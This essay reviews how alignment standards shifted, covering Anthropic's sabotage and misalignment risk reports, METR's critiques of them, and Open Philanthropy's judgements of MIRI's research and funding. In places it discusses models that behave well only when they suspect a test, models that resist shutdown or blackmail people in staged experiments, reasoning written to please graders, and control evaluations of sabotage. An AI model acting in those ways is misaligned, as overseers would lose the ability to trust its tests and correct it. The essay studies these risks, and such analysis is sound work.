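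A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is close to a safety case for the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. It rates the risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk is low, but warns that the evaluations could miss some misaligned reasoning.

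Anthropic now publishes a risk report every few months. In February 2026 it rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "very low", and in August it raised the rating to "low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to the recent hacking incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let outsiders make a similar assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside the companies.

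Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight claims in its argument about misalignment. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use in secret. Three more concern what the models are inclined to do. Anthropic expects little harm from the faults it knows about, and little from hidden faults that appear only in particular contexts. It thinks it very unlikely that the models have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere, which it calls "pervasive".

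Two further claims concern what would happen if a model were misaligned. Anthropic thinks its safeguards, which include monitoring and restricted computing environments, would probably prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment were known or limited to certain contexts. If it were hidden and pervasive, Anthropic thinks they would be only "somewhat likely" to do so. The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, and that there is little risk from misalignment that somebody deliberately builds into a model.

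The safeguards are weakest against hidden, pervasive misalignment, so Anthropic relies heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. It supports this claim with four kinds of evidence, none of which it considers decisive. It judges that its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current models' behaviour make such misalignment "unlikely", and that its experience with deliberately adversarial training and its review of how it trained the current models make it "somewhat unlikely".

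Several weak arguments can make a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four arguments had a one in five chance of wrongly clearing a badly misaligned model. If they failed independently, all four would wrongly clear such a model about once in 625 cases. If they all failed for the same reason, the chance would be one in five. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would undermine at least two of the arguments, because much of what Anthropic knows about its earlier models also comes from testing them. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

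The review of training also has problems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses several mishaps, including a production training run in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader, making the reasoning a poorer guide to why the model acts as it does.

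Tests can also become less informative as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a 2026 commentary for security specialists, points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research have saturated. Models now score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer show how much more capable a new model is.

### METR's review of October 2026

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the claim that, as of July, misalignment in Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

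So they accepted the conclusion but did not accept that Anthropic had shown it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. The second criticism is more serious, because a method that yields the rating "low" regardless of the actual risk provides no evidence about it.

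Some of the reviewers' doubts came from examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of the public version could have come away more reassured than the full evidence warranted.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but changed none of their conclusions.

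In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for the risks of automating AI research. METR had much more access when it reviewed the same subject in the August report, including a private version and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

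A model can pose a low risk without being aligned. Suppose, for example, that there is a 20 percent chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and a 0.1 percent chance that a misaligned model with its abilities could cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is one in 5,000, which many people would call low. Now suppose the next model is just as likely to be misaligned but much more capable, so the second figure rises to 10 percent. The overall risk is then one in 50.

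METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic therefore gets weaker as models improve. It was already in some doubt in August, when Anthropic revealed an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5. MIRI's demands were about systems capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and METR's reason no longer applies to those.

### What happened to the old demands

Four of MIRI's demands can be compared with what developers and evaluators do now. The second column gives the demand in its theory-first form.

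| Demand | What theory-first researchers wanted | Nearest test in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals stay stable when a system modifies itself | A theory showing that each version would preserve its goals in the next | None of the eight claims in Anthropic's argument about misalignment is that goals would survive self-modification. For AI that speeds up AI research, the company watches the pace of progress, as SiliconANGLE reports. | Dropped |
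| The system accepts shutdown | An agent with no motive to resist, which builds only machines that also obey | Researchers stage scenarios and see whether models resist, as in the experiments that Lynch and colleagues recall. | Weakened |
| Somebody can explain why safety holds | An explanation that still applies when the system is more capable than people | Developers write risk reports or safety cases. For Jurkovic and colleagues, the best reason to accept the latest one was that the models' capabilities were limited. | Renamed and weakened |
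| People have good reason for confidence before deployment | Enough understanding in advance, and a willingness to abandon methods that fail | Anthropic has a review process before internal use. Calvin's list, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes the loss of its unilateral commitments to stop. | Kept as a procedure, weakened as a condition |

Goal stability has disappeared most completely from what counts as success, even though models already help to make their successors. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 to write software and generate training data for AI. The company thinks self-improvement may start to become a concern when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI helped. But the pace of progress doesn't show whether a model has passed a fault to its successor, since a model could pass on a subtle fault while speeding up research only slightly.

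There is a reasonable case for dropping the demand for a guarantee that covers every later generation of a system. Yudkowsky imagined a system that rewrites its own code, perhaps thousands of times, with nobody checking the result. Today people train each new model and can test it before they use it. This argument depends on the tests being good enough to catch a fault that a model has inherited, and it weakens if models take over the testing. Claude has already reviewed the transcripts in Anthropic's search for incidents, and the August report includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment.

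The shutdown test used to be about a model's motives and is now about its behaviour. If a model stops blackmailing people in staged scenarios, it may have lost its motive to resist, or it may have learned to recognize that kind of scenario. Theory-first researchers wanted to rule out the second possibility by design, but as their own work on compensation terms showed, they never found a design that did so. Developers who dropped this stricter condition therefore had no working solution available.

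The standard that developers should be confident a model is safe before deploying it has survived best, because they still review their models and publish reasons for thinking them safe. But they now have more freedom to proceed when those reasons are poor, whereas MIRI had considered failure to achieve corrigibility reason enough to abandon a project. Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models, abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

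This change counts against the claim that criteria weakened because their defenders lost standing. Anthropic, one of the richest companies in AI, gave up a strict commitment of its own that had nothing to do with agent foundations. A shortage of grants for theorists can't easily explain that. Competition between developers is a more obvious explanation, and it could have weakened MIRI's criteria too, however much money MIRI had.

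### What researchers still believe

People can continue to believe that alignment requires something after tests and company rules stop demanding it. For example, Anthropic warns that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, which is close to MIRI's old reason for distrusting tests on weaker systems. MIRI thought people needed to resolve this uncertainty before building a stronger system, but Anthropic lists it as a limitation of an assessment that still ends in a rating of "low".

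Some researchers therefore seem to consider an explanation of why safety would hold at higher levels of capability necessary, without using it as a test. METR's reviewers apparently want more than current methods provide, since they distinguish a low risk of catastrophe from evidence that rules out misalignment. METR (2025) had also planned to start work on alignment safety cases in 2026. This doesn't show that the reviewers want the kind of theory MIRI sought, because better tests and monitoring might satisfy them.

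A formal account of goal stability, by contrast, fits better under "no longer demanded". Developers don't test for it, and Anthropic doesn't list its absence as a limitation in its argument about misalignment. Some theorists still work on successor agents, and MIRI now wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI, so the demand still has some supporters even though it is no longer among developers' criteria.

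Ngo thinks the change extends beyond the tests to researchers' aims. In his view, most alignment researchers have stopped seeking deep scientific understanding, and agent foundations is the only part of the field that consistently seeks it. He makes a partial exception for mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside neural networks, because he thinks some of that work could lead to a scientific revolution. Ngo himself favours agent foundations, and researchers' aims are hard to infer from their papers. A researcher who runs only behavioural tests may still believe that a solution needs a theory but not know how to find one.

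There doesn't seem to be a published survey of what alignment researchers think a solution requires, though one could help. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, or of how likely it is to cause a disaster, don't provide this information. A researcher might expect things to go well because they think theory is unnecessary, or because they expect somebody to find the right theory in time.

A useful survey would need to ask at least two separate questions: whether people must be able to explain why a superhuman system would stay safe before they call alignment solved, and whether a developer should hold back its next model until somebody has such an explanation. The senior researcher who advised Ngo to try Claude might well answer yes to the first. People who think the next model will be too weak to cause a catastrophe could consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second. The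 survey should also ask when respondents entered the field and whether they have changed their minds. If veterans mostly answered yes to the first question and newcomers had never considered it, that would suggest that the field's views shifted because its membership changed. If many veterans had switched to no and could say why, they were probably persuaded by arguments against the theory-first view.

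## How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI, 2012 to 2020

Researchers seldom publish their reasons for ignoring someone else's research programme, but Open Philanthropy's staff published long accounts of why they doubted MIRI's, even though they funded it. Some of their reasons concerned MIRI's arguments or the quality of its papers, and others concerned who else thought well of MIRI. The more weight the staff gave to other people's opinions of MIRI, the more this case supports the claim that theorists lost their standing without losing the argument.

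### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky explained why he would not recommend donating to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute (Karnofsky 2012). He was co-executive director of GiveWell at the time and later led Open Philanthropy.

Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if someone built an AI to maximize a supposedly Friendly goal, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. The proof might contain an error, or its definition of safety might be wrong. He quoted Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, as saying that cryptographers still make both kinds of mistake after decades of practice. The AI's model of the world might also have a flaw that appeared only after the AI had changed its surroundings. MIRI distrusted testing because small mistakes could be fatal, which was also roughly why Karnofsky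 distrusted untested theory.

He also accused the institute of ignoring a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Tools and agents both calculate which action would best achieve a goal. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only shows it to a person, as Google Maps shows a route without driving the car. Karnofsky thought a very capable tool could help people work out how to build a safe agent, and that its help would make any earlier theory of Friendliness obsolete. More generally, he thought it over 90 percent likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

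Someone could answer these arguments without knowing anything about the institute's reputation. Yudkowsky gave a first answer in the comments on Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He allowed that tools might be somewhat safer, but thought the mathematics of a tool wasn't much easier to get right, even if the word "tool" sounds safer in English.

The rest of the critique was about the organization. Karnofsky complained that it published little, avoided objective tests of its abilities, and had lost about $119,000 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,000. He also complained that it lacked impressive endorsements, because he thought a group that argued well for something so important should have won over more impressive people. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, reviewed a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct,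 especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in writing.

By Karnofsky's later account, endorsements mattered much more to his thinking than their place in the critique suggests. He recalls in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that he first met MIRI's ideas in 2007 and felt unqualified to judge them. He took the lack of support from people with relevant-seeming expertise as the most important fact about MIRI. It suggested to him that experts had strong objections they weren't bothering to state. By 2012 his best guess was that those objections had something to do with tools and agents. So he believed the tool argument partly because it would explain the experts' silence.

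Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know people who worked on machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics, or afraid of looking unserious, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. In 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made much the same case as MIRI. The book got a lot of favourable attention, though Karnofsky would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use anything like his tool argument. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, and now thought that agents might be easier to build than tools.

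Karnofsky concluded that no existing field contained the experts he had been waiting for. A summary on Open Philanthropy's blog says no discipline could count as "the locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI. He resolved to be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsement as evidence against an argument. That changed his view of whether alignment was a real problem, but it didn't settle whether MIRI's mathematics was good or would help solve it.

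### Five results and twelve reviewers

By 2016 Open Philanthropy had made AI risk one of its priorities and had to decide how much to give MIRI. Open Philanthropy (2016) describes an unusually thorough review. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, because a grant would pay for more people like them. The selection also avoided older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers.

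Four technical advisers helped Open Philanthropy judge MIRI: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

| Result | What it was about | Who reviewed it | Reception |
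|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Software that reasons about its own proofs | One outsider, two advisers | Technically impressive |
| *Optimal Predictors* (draft) | Estimating answers that are too costly to compute | Two outsiders, two advisers | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Probabilities for mathematical statements that respect logical relations | Two outsiders, two advisers | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
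| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Learning patterns when the right answers arrive late | Two outsiders, two advisers | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Learning patterns and logical relations together | Dewey and Christiano, after a presentation | No outside review |

The reviewers' reports on the first result show that a paper's quality and its relevance can differ. The paper built a working version of the descending ladder of theories that MIRI had met in the Löbian obstacle. A program that assumes the existence of a certain number of very large infinite sets can check a successor that assumes one fewer. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimates that about 20 people in the world had the background to start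 such a project immediately. The reviewer calls the paper an important milestone but notes that the method had not yet been tried on an actual self-updating program.

One of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was "really unexcited about this as safety research". They expected AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped, so they thought an obstacle for theorem provers probably wouldn't matter. The other adviser was also sceptical but thought the paper about as promising as other proposals in AI safety, and warned that anyone who thought the question had an obvious answer had probably not engaged with MIRI's argument.

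*Inductive Coherence* did worse. It defined a property that a reasoner's probabilities should have and gave an algorithm that achieves it. One outside reviewer noted that the algorithm takes doubly exponential time. If that means 2^(2^n) steps for the nth estimate, the tenth estimate takes more than 10^308 steps. The reviewer also suspected that anyone who stopped the algorithm early couldn't tell how close its answer was to the final one. An adviser objected that a reasoner could have the property and still be certain today of something it hadn't proved, as long as it would eventually correct itself. The adviser thought that what mattered for safety was whether a system with a fixed amount of computation was behaving reasonably now, and preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training method's tendency to overestimate how good a situation is.

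Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, accepted many of these criticisms. A reviewer had found gaps in the proofs in *Asymptotic Convergence*, and MIRI issued clarifications. Soares agreed that neither this paper nor *Inductive Coherence* was particularly compelling on its own. They interested MIRI because one showed how to respect logical relations, the other showed how to learn from patterns, and the obvious methods for doing each were incompatible. Trying to combine the two had led to logical induction. He counted any computable algorithm as progress, whatever its running time, because earlier ideal reasoners weren't computable at all.

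The outside reviewers saw the steps towards MIRI's best result but not the result itself, which MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential. MIRI chose what to submit and when to publish, so this was hardly Open Philanthropy's fault, but it makes the review a poor measure of the best work MIRI could do.

### What the reviewers concluded

In judging technical quality, Open Philanthropy compared all the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

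Yudkowsky gave a reason for this before the reviews began, in an email that Soares reproduces. He thought that a technique people could use in a safe AI would probably have a very simple core that takes three paragraphs to explain and looks obvious afterwards, and that where MIRI's solutions looked difficult, its researchers were still confused. On this view, a funder can learn almost nothing about a proof's value from its difficulty. The view may well be right about important ideas, but it also makes MIRI very hard to test. If simple results look trivial and difficult ones are a sign of confusion, a funder needs some other way to tell a good year from a bad one.

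The advisers' judgement of the work's relevance was more damaging. They generally didn't believe that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, within 20 years. Half of that time has now passed and deep learning still drives progress in AI, so the advisers chose the right case to worry about. It is harder to say whether HRAD would have helped in that case, since nobody developed it far enough to try.

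Soares didn't dispute the forecast that people would by default build powerful AI without understanding how it reasons. But he thought that aligning such a system without that understanding would be much harder than the advisers believed, and that basic research had a better chance than they supposed of changing which kind of AI people built first. Neither side could settle these points by checking the proofs in MIRI's papers. Soares blamed part of the difficulty on mathematical intuitions that he couldn't yet put into words.

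### Why MIRI still received $500,000

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It would have given about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, if it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible. MIRI (2016) called the grant its largest to date and described the reviews as "generally negative".

Open Philanthropy had several reasons for making a grant at all. It wasn't confident in its own assessment, because few people were clearly qualified to judge MIRI's work. Christiano had thought about these problems longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. There was also some chance that MIRI's research would improve, since it had just announced a second agenda closer to machine learning. MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention, and had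 inspired or helped other useful researchers. The grant also included a sort of participation fee for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

Most of these reasons would apply even if MIRI's theorems were worthless. They are about rewarding MIRI for noticing the problem early or hedging against a mistake by the reviewers, not about whether HRAD was likely to work.

Reputation affected the decision in two other ways. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid of being associated with MIRI. It also found the right amount so hard to determine that it thought a case could be made for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, so it chose the figure it thought would most accurately signal its attitude. A funder this influential had some reason to worry about signals,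 since other donors could read a large grant as a recommendation. But this means that the grant was $500,000 rather than $1.5 million partly because of how it would look.

### Dewey's assessment of HRAD

Open Philanthropy had promised to explain its reasoning about relevance. Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, did so. He had found it hard to get a crisp argument out of many conversations with MIRI, so he wrote down the version he found most compelling:

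1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once some systems become capable enough.
2. If people lack a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes in designing one.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. People should therefore aim to understand deeply what they are building, and should start with such a description.

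Dewey agreed that the impact would be huge and that, for certain systems, there would be a point after which nobody could intervene. He accepted a weaker form of the third premise, that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed with MIRI that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they had some description of what it was doing that made them confident it would be aligned.

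That is close to MIRI's demand for justified confidence, and it includes part of MIRI's demand for an explanation. Open Philanthropy's lead on technical AI safety doubted that HRAD would meet MIRI's demand, but he did not reject the demand itself.

Dewey mainly doubted that HRAD would apply to real systems, and put the chance that it would at perhaps 25 percent. He could find no case of anyone using a complete description of reasoning, built up from axioms, to predict, explain or fix a problem in a working AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, but at most it had inspired a couple of researchers. He also suspected that any practical approximation would lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

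He also doubted HRAD because few AI researchers supported it. Given both doubts, he estimated about a 20 percent chance that HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI if the work matured and they did little other alignment research.

He then halved this to about 10 percent because he thought other research could serve the same purpose, mainly training a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. If people endorsed every step of a system's reasoning, a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps they had endorsed. He expected problems with this approach to show up early enough for researchers to notice if they needed something like HRAD, though he admitted that some failures would appear only in very capable systems.

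A commenter on Dewey's post worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticized it. Christiano replied that it was also more concrete, which made it easier to criticize, and that many of its problems would eventually arise for MIRI too.

In his reply to Dewey, Soares called the four-step argument a decent summary but changed the third premise. He meant that some choices that look small early in a design later make the system extremely hard to align. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice was still a major source of security holes decades later. Soares didn't think that any small bug would end the world, or that the code of an advanced AI had to be literally proven safe.

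Soares also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory helps, because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He preferred the example of Bayesian probability, which helps people design and justify machine learning methods. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that basic theory never helps, but Dewey's complaint was narrower. It concerned complete descriptions of AI systems, and Bayesian probability isn't one and nobody needs it to be.

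### Few supporters as evidence

Dewey's appeal to weak support is the clearest case where standing among AI researchers affected a judgement about theory. He argued that if HRAD were good basic science, he would expect a reasonable number of AI researchers to recognize it, even if its style was unfamiliar. He expected MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual way of writing to explain some of the lack of interest.

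He gave reasons for thinking MIRI's reputation wasn't the whole problem. The reviewers had generally described MIRI's papers thoughtfully and had praised one of them, which he wouldn't expect from people who were merely prejudiced. Researchers had also taken up some of MIRI's other topics, which a bad reputation should have discouraged too. For example, students and staff at Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley were working on corrigibility.

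But Dewey also described a case in which the same evidence would have misled him. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had examined it seriously told him so. But it had won far fewer supporters among professional philosophers than he would have expected. He attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication, and kept his high opinion of the work. He didn't do the same for HRAD because he knew of no comparable group of outsiders who had studied it and liked it.

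This is consistent, but it depends heavily on the technical advisers, whose assessment Dewey called probably the biggest single piece of evidence on this point. A commenter noticed that all four had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach that used it. Another replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning. The first commenter then named others, including Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski.

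A neutral panel may have been impossible, because most people who knew agent foundations well had chosen to work on it. Christiano's view was valuable because he was a partial exception, and he was more favourable to the work than his colleagues were.

Dewey counted HRAD's weak support against it twice, first in judging whether it was right and again in judging whether to fund it. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both AI and its risks, and HRAD was less useful for this because it attracted few AI researchers. This reasoning could become self-fulfilling, because a field with little money also has fewer students and posts to attract researchers. Dewey partly offset his objection to funding HRAD by considering that a funder's money makes more difference in a neglected field. He concluded that MIRI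 was about the right size, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

### The grants of 2017 to 2020

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy (2017) says that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. The change was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. At least one close adviser and the machine learning community generally regarded this researcher as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was comparably excited.

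Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement.

A glowing review is weaker evidence when it comes from whichever of many readers liked the work most. Suppose an outstanding researcher has a 20 percent chance of giving a valuable result a glowing review and a 2 percent chance of giving a worthless one the same. If a funder picks one such researcher at random and gets a glowing review, the odds that the result is valuable improve tenfold. But if 50 such researchers have looked at the result and the funder hears from whoever liked it most, there is a 64 percent chance of a glowing review even when the result is worthless, so the review less than doubles the odds. In its account, Open Philanthropy doesn't say how many people had looked at the result, and it describes the reviewer's reputation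 in more detail than the reviewer's reasons.

Good Ventures records a further two-year grant of $2,652,500 for alignment research, workshops, internships and a summer fellows programme, but doesn't explain the amount. A two-year grant of about $7.7 million followed in 2020. The table lists these grants with three other early ones.

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Years covered | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
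| Future of Life Institute, towards a competition for research grants | 2015 | $1.19 million | Single contribution | n/a |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | $5.56 million | 5 | $1.11 million |
| MIRI | 2016 | $0.5 million | 1 | $0.5 million |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | 3 | $10 million |
| MIRI | 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 | $1.25 million |
| MIRI | 2019 | $2.65 million | 2 | $1.33 million |
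| MIRI | 2020 | $7.7 million | 2 | $3.85 million |

*Timeline of AI safety* lists Open Philanthropy's 2017 grants to OpenAI and MIRI side by side. OpenAI received eight times as much as MIRI over the same number of years, and about twice as much as MIRI's four grants combined. Anyone who shares Ngo's view that prestige shaped the field could cite this difference as evidence. But the OpenAI grant also gave Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board and a chance to influence its governance, so the amount wasn't simply a judgment of research quality.

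The choice of advisers is a better reason to ask whether Open Philanthropy applied the same standards to MIRI and OpenAI. The commenter who questioned that choice for the MIRI review also pointed out that two of the advisers, Christiano and Amodei, worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy didn't appear to have asked anyone inclined to be critical of OpenAI, such as an HRAD researcher, for a similar assessment of it. Even a commenter who thought the OpenAI grant was a pretty good idea agreed that Open Philanthropy's public explanation of the grant reflected poorly on it.

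Berkeley's centre is a fairer comparison because it was also a research group. It got about twice as much per year as MIRI did in 2016, and slightly less than MIRI did from 2017. The Future of Life Institute used its money for grants to other people's projects, so its funding is weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy ranked theory against experiment.

Open Philanthropy thus increased its funding for MIRI while its own advisers remained sceptical, so hostile reviews did not cut off the theorists' money in these years. MIRI's share of the field's funding could still have fallen, since Open Philanthropy's single grant to OpenAI was larger than any MIRI could hope for. If funding explains why the theory-first criteria later faded, the cause must be either that shrinking share or events after 2020.

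### Argument, quality and prestige

Open Philanthropy's staff gave several kinds of reasons, and sorting them takes some judgement. In the table, "argument" means a claim that someone could assess without knowing who made it, "quality" means evidence about the work or the people doing it, and "prestige" means other people's opinion of the work or those people.

| Stated reason | Year | Kind | Effect on support |
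|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can rely on a complex theory without testing it | 2012 | Argument | Against |
| Tools are safer than agents | 2012 | Argument | Against |
| MIRI has few impressive endorsements | 2012 | Prestige | Against |
| MIRI publishes little and lost money to theft | 2012 | Quality | Against |
| HRAD probably won't help with deep learning | 2016 | Argument | Against |
| Most of the reviewed papers are unimpressive | 2016 | Quality | Against |
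| MIRI puts off mainstream researchers | 2016 | Prestige | Against |
| MIRI described the alignment problem early | 2016 | Quality | For |
| A large grant would look like a strong endorsement | 2016 | Prestige | Against |
| Nobody has used a complete axiomatic description to fix a real AI system | 2017 | Argument | Against |
| HRAD has few strong advocates | 2017 | Prestige, used as evidence of quality | Against |
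| HRAD attracts few new people to the field | 2017 | Prestige | Against |
| Other people neglect HRAD | 2017 | Argument | For |
| An outstanding researcher praised logical induction | 2017 | Quality and prestige | For |

The reasons differ so much in weight that counting rows wouldn't be very informative. The objections about relevance probably mattered most in 2016, when Open Philanthropy said it had turned down the larger grant primarily because of its strong reservations about agent foundations. Those objections would stand whatever the reviewers' reputations. Prestige seems to have mattered most before 2012, when Karnofsky hadn't yet found an argument he trusted, and in 2017, when it helped MIRI.

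A funder that can't judge the mathematics can reasonably rely on expert opinion, as long as the experts are answering something they know about. A computer scientist can say whether a proof has gaps or how many people could have written it. The 2016 reviewers did this well, and MIRI corrected a paper because of them. But Karnofsky had concluded by then that no field had experts on questions such as whether a theorem about ideal reasoners will help to align a machine that nobody has built. Machine learning researchers' lack of enthusiasm was still some evidence, since they knew a lot about the systems that people were likely to build, but it deserved much less weight than their opinion of the proofs.

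MIRI's alternative was for people to talk with it at length. Dewey did that for about 100 hours and ended up at 10 percent. Critics could fairly ask how much longer a funder has to listen before its continued doubt counts as evidence against MIRI's approach.

A better test was available in principle. Dewey thought that trying to apply HRAD-style descriptions to existing systems would be very informative, and that success was the most likely thing to change his mind. In the discussion below his post, he suggested AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as an example. AlphaGo has to estimate the results of calculations it has no time to finish, which is the kind of uncertainty MIRI had been studying. If MIRI had used its theory to predict how such a program would fail, a funder could have checked the prediction against the program's games.

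## Where alignment money went after 2020

In 2020 Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI, $7.7 million over two years. A year later it invited anyone to propose an alignment project on deep learning systems, offering up to $1 million per project for up to two years. Each project had to fit one of four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving the human feedback that trains AI systems, interpreting neural networks, and making models truthful and honest.

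Open Philanthropy still had much the same worry as MIRI. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who wrote the call's account of the risks, described a system that learns the wrong objective in training and behaves well until people deploy it. They wanted to make it easier to build powerful systems and be "highly certain" that the systems' objectives were desirable, which is close to MIRI's demand for justified confidence. But they considered only AI built from large neural networks, and none of the call's four directions was aimed at a theory of agents.

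Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients, nearly all at universities. Their awards came to $16.6 million in April 2022. Eight recipients worked on truthful AI, seven on human feedback and six on interpretability. MIRI's 2020 grant was almost half as large as these awards combined, so theorists were not yet poorly funded by comparison.

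### The 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research over five months, with more available if enough applications were good. It listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites. It set a high bar for proposals in three areas and advised applicants who had a choice to pick something else.

Most of the starred areas involve provoking or catching misbehaviour in language models. For example, in a control evaluation, one team plays a model that is secretly trying to sabotage its developers, and another team tries to get useful work out of the model without letting the sabotage succeed.

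A cluster called "Trust from first principles" included theoretical work. One of its two areas, marked with a star, was estimating how often a model will do something very rare. Suppose a model fails disastrously on one input in ten million. A developer who tests a million random inputs has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure, but a billion uses would produce about a hundred failures. Theorists hope to calculate such a probability from the activity inside the network instead of waiting for a failure. They can check their methods on events just common enough to count by running the model many times.

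The other area was the theory of inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to produce one network rather than another that fits the data equally well. A good theory might say how likely training is to produce a model that schemes against its developers. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the call, requires theorists in this area to check that real neural networks don't commonly violate their claims. It also recommends thorough experiments over mathematics when experiments can answer the question.

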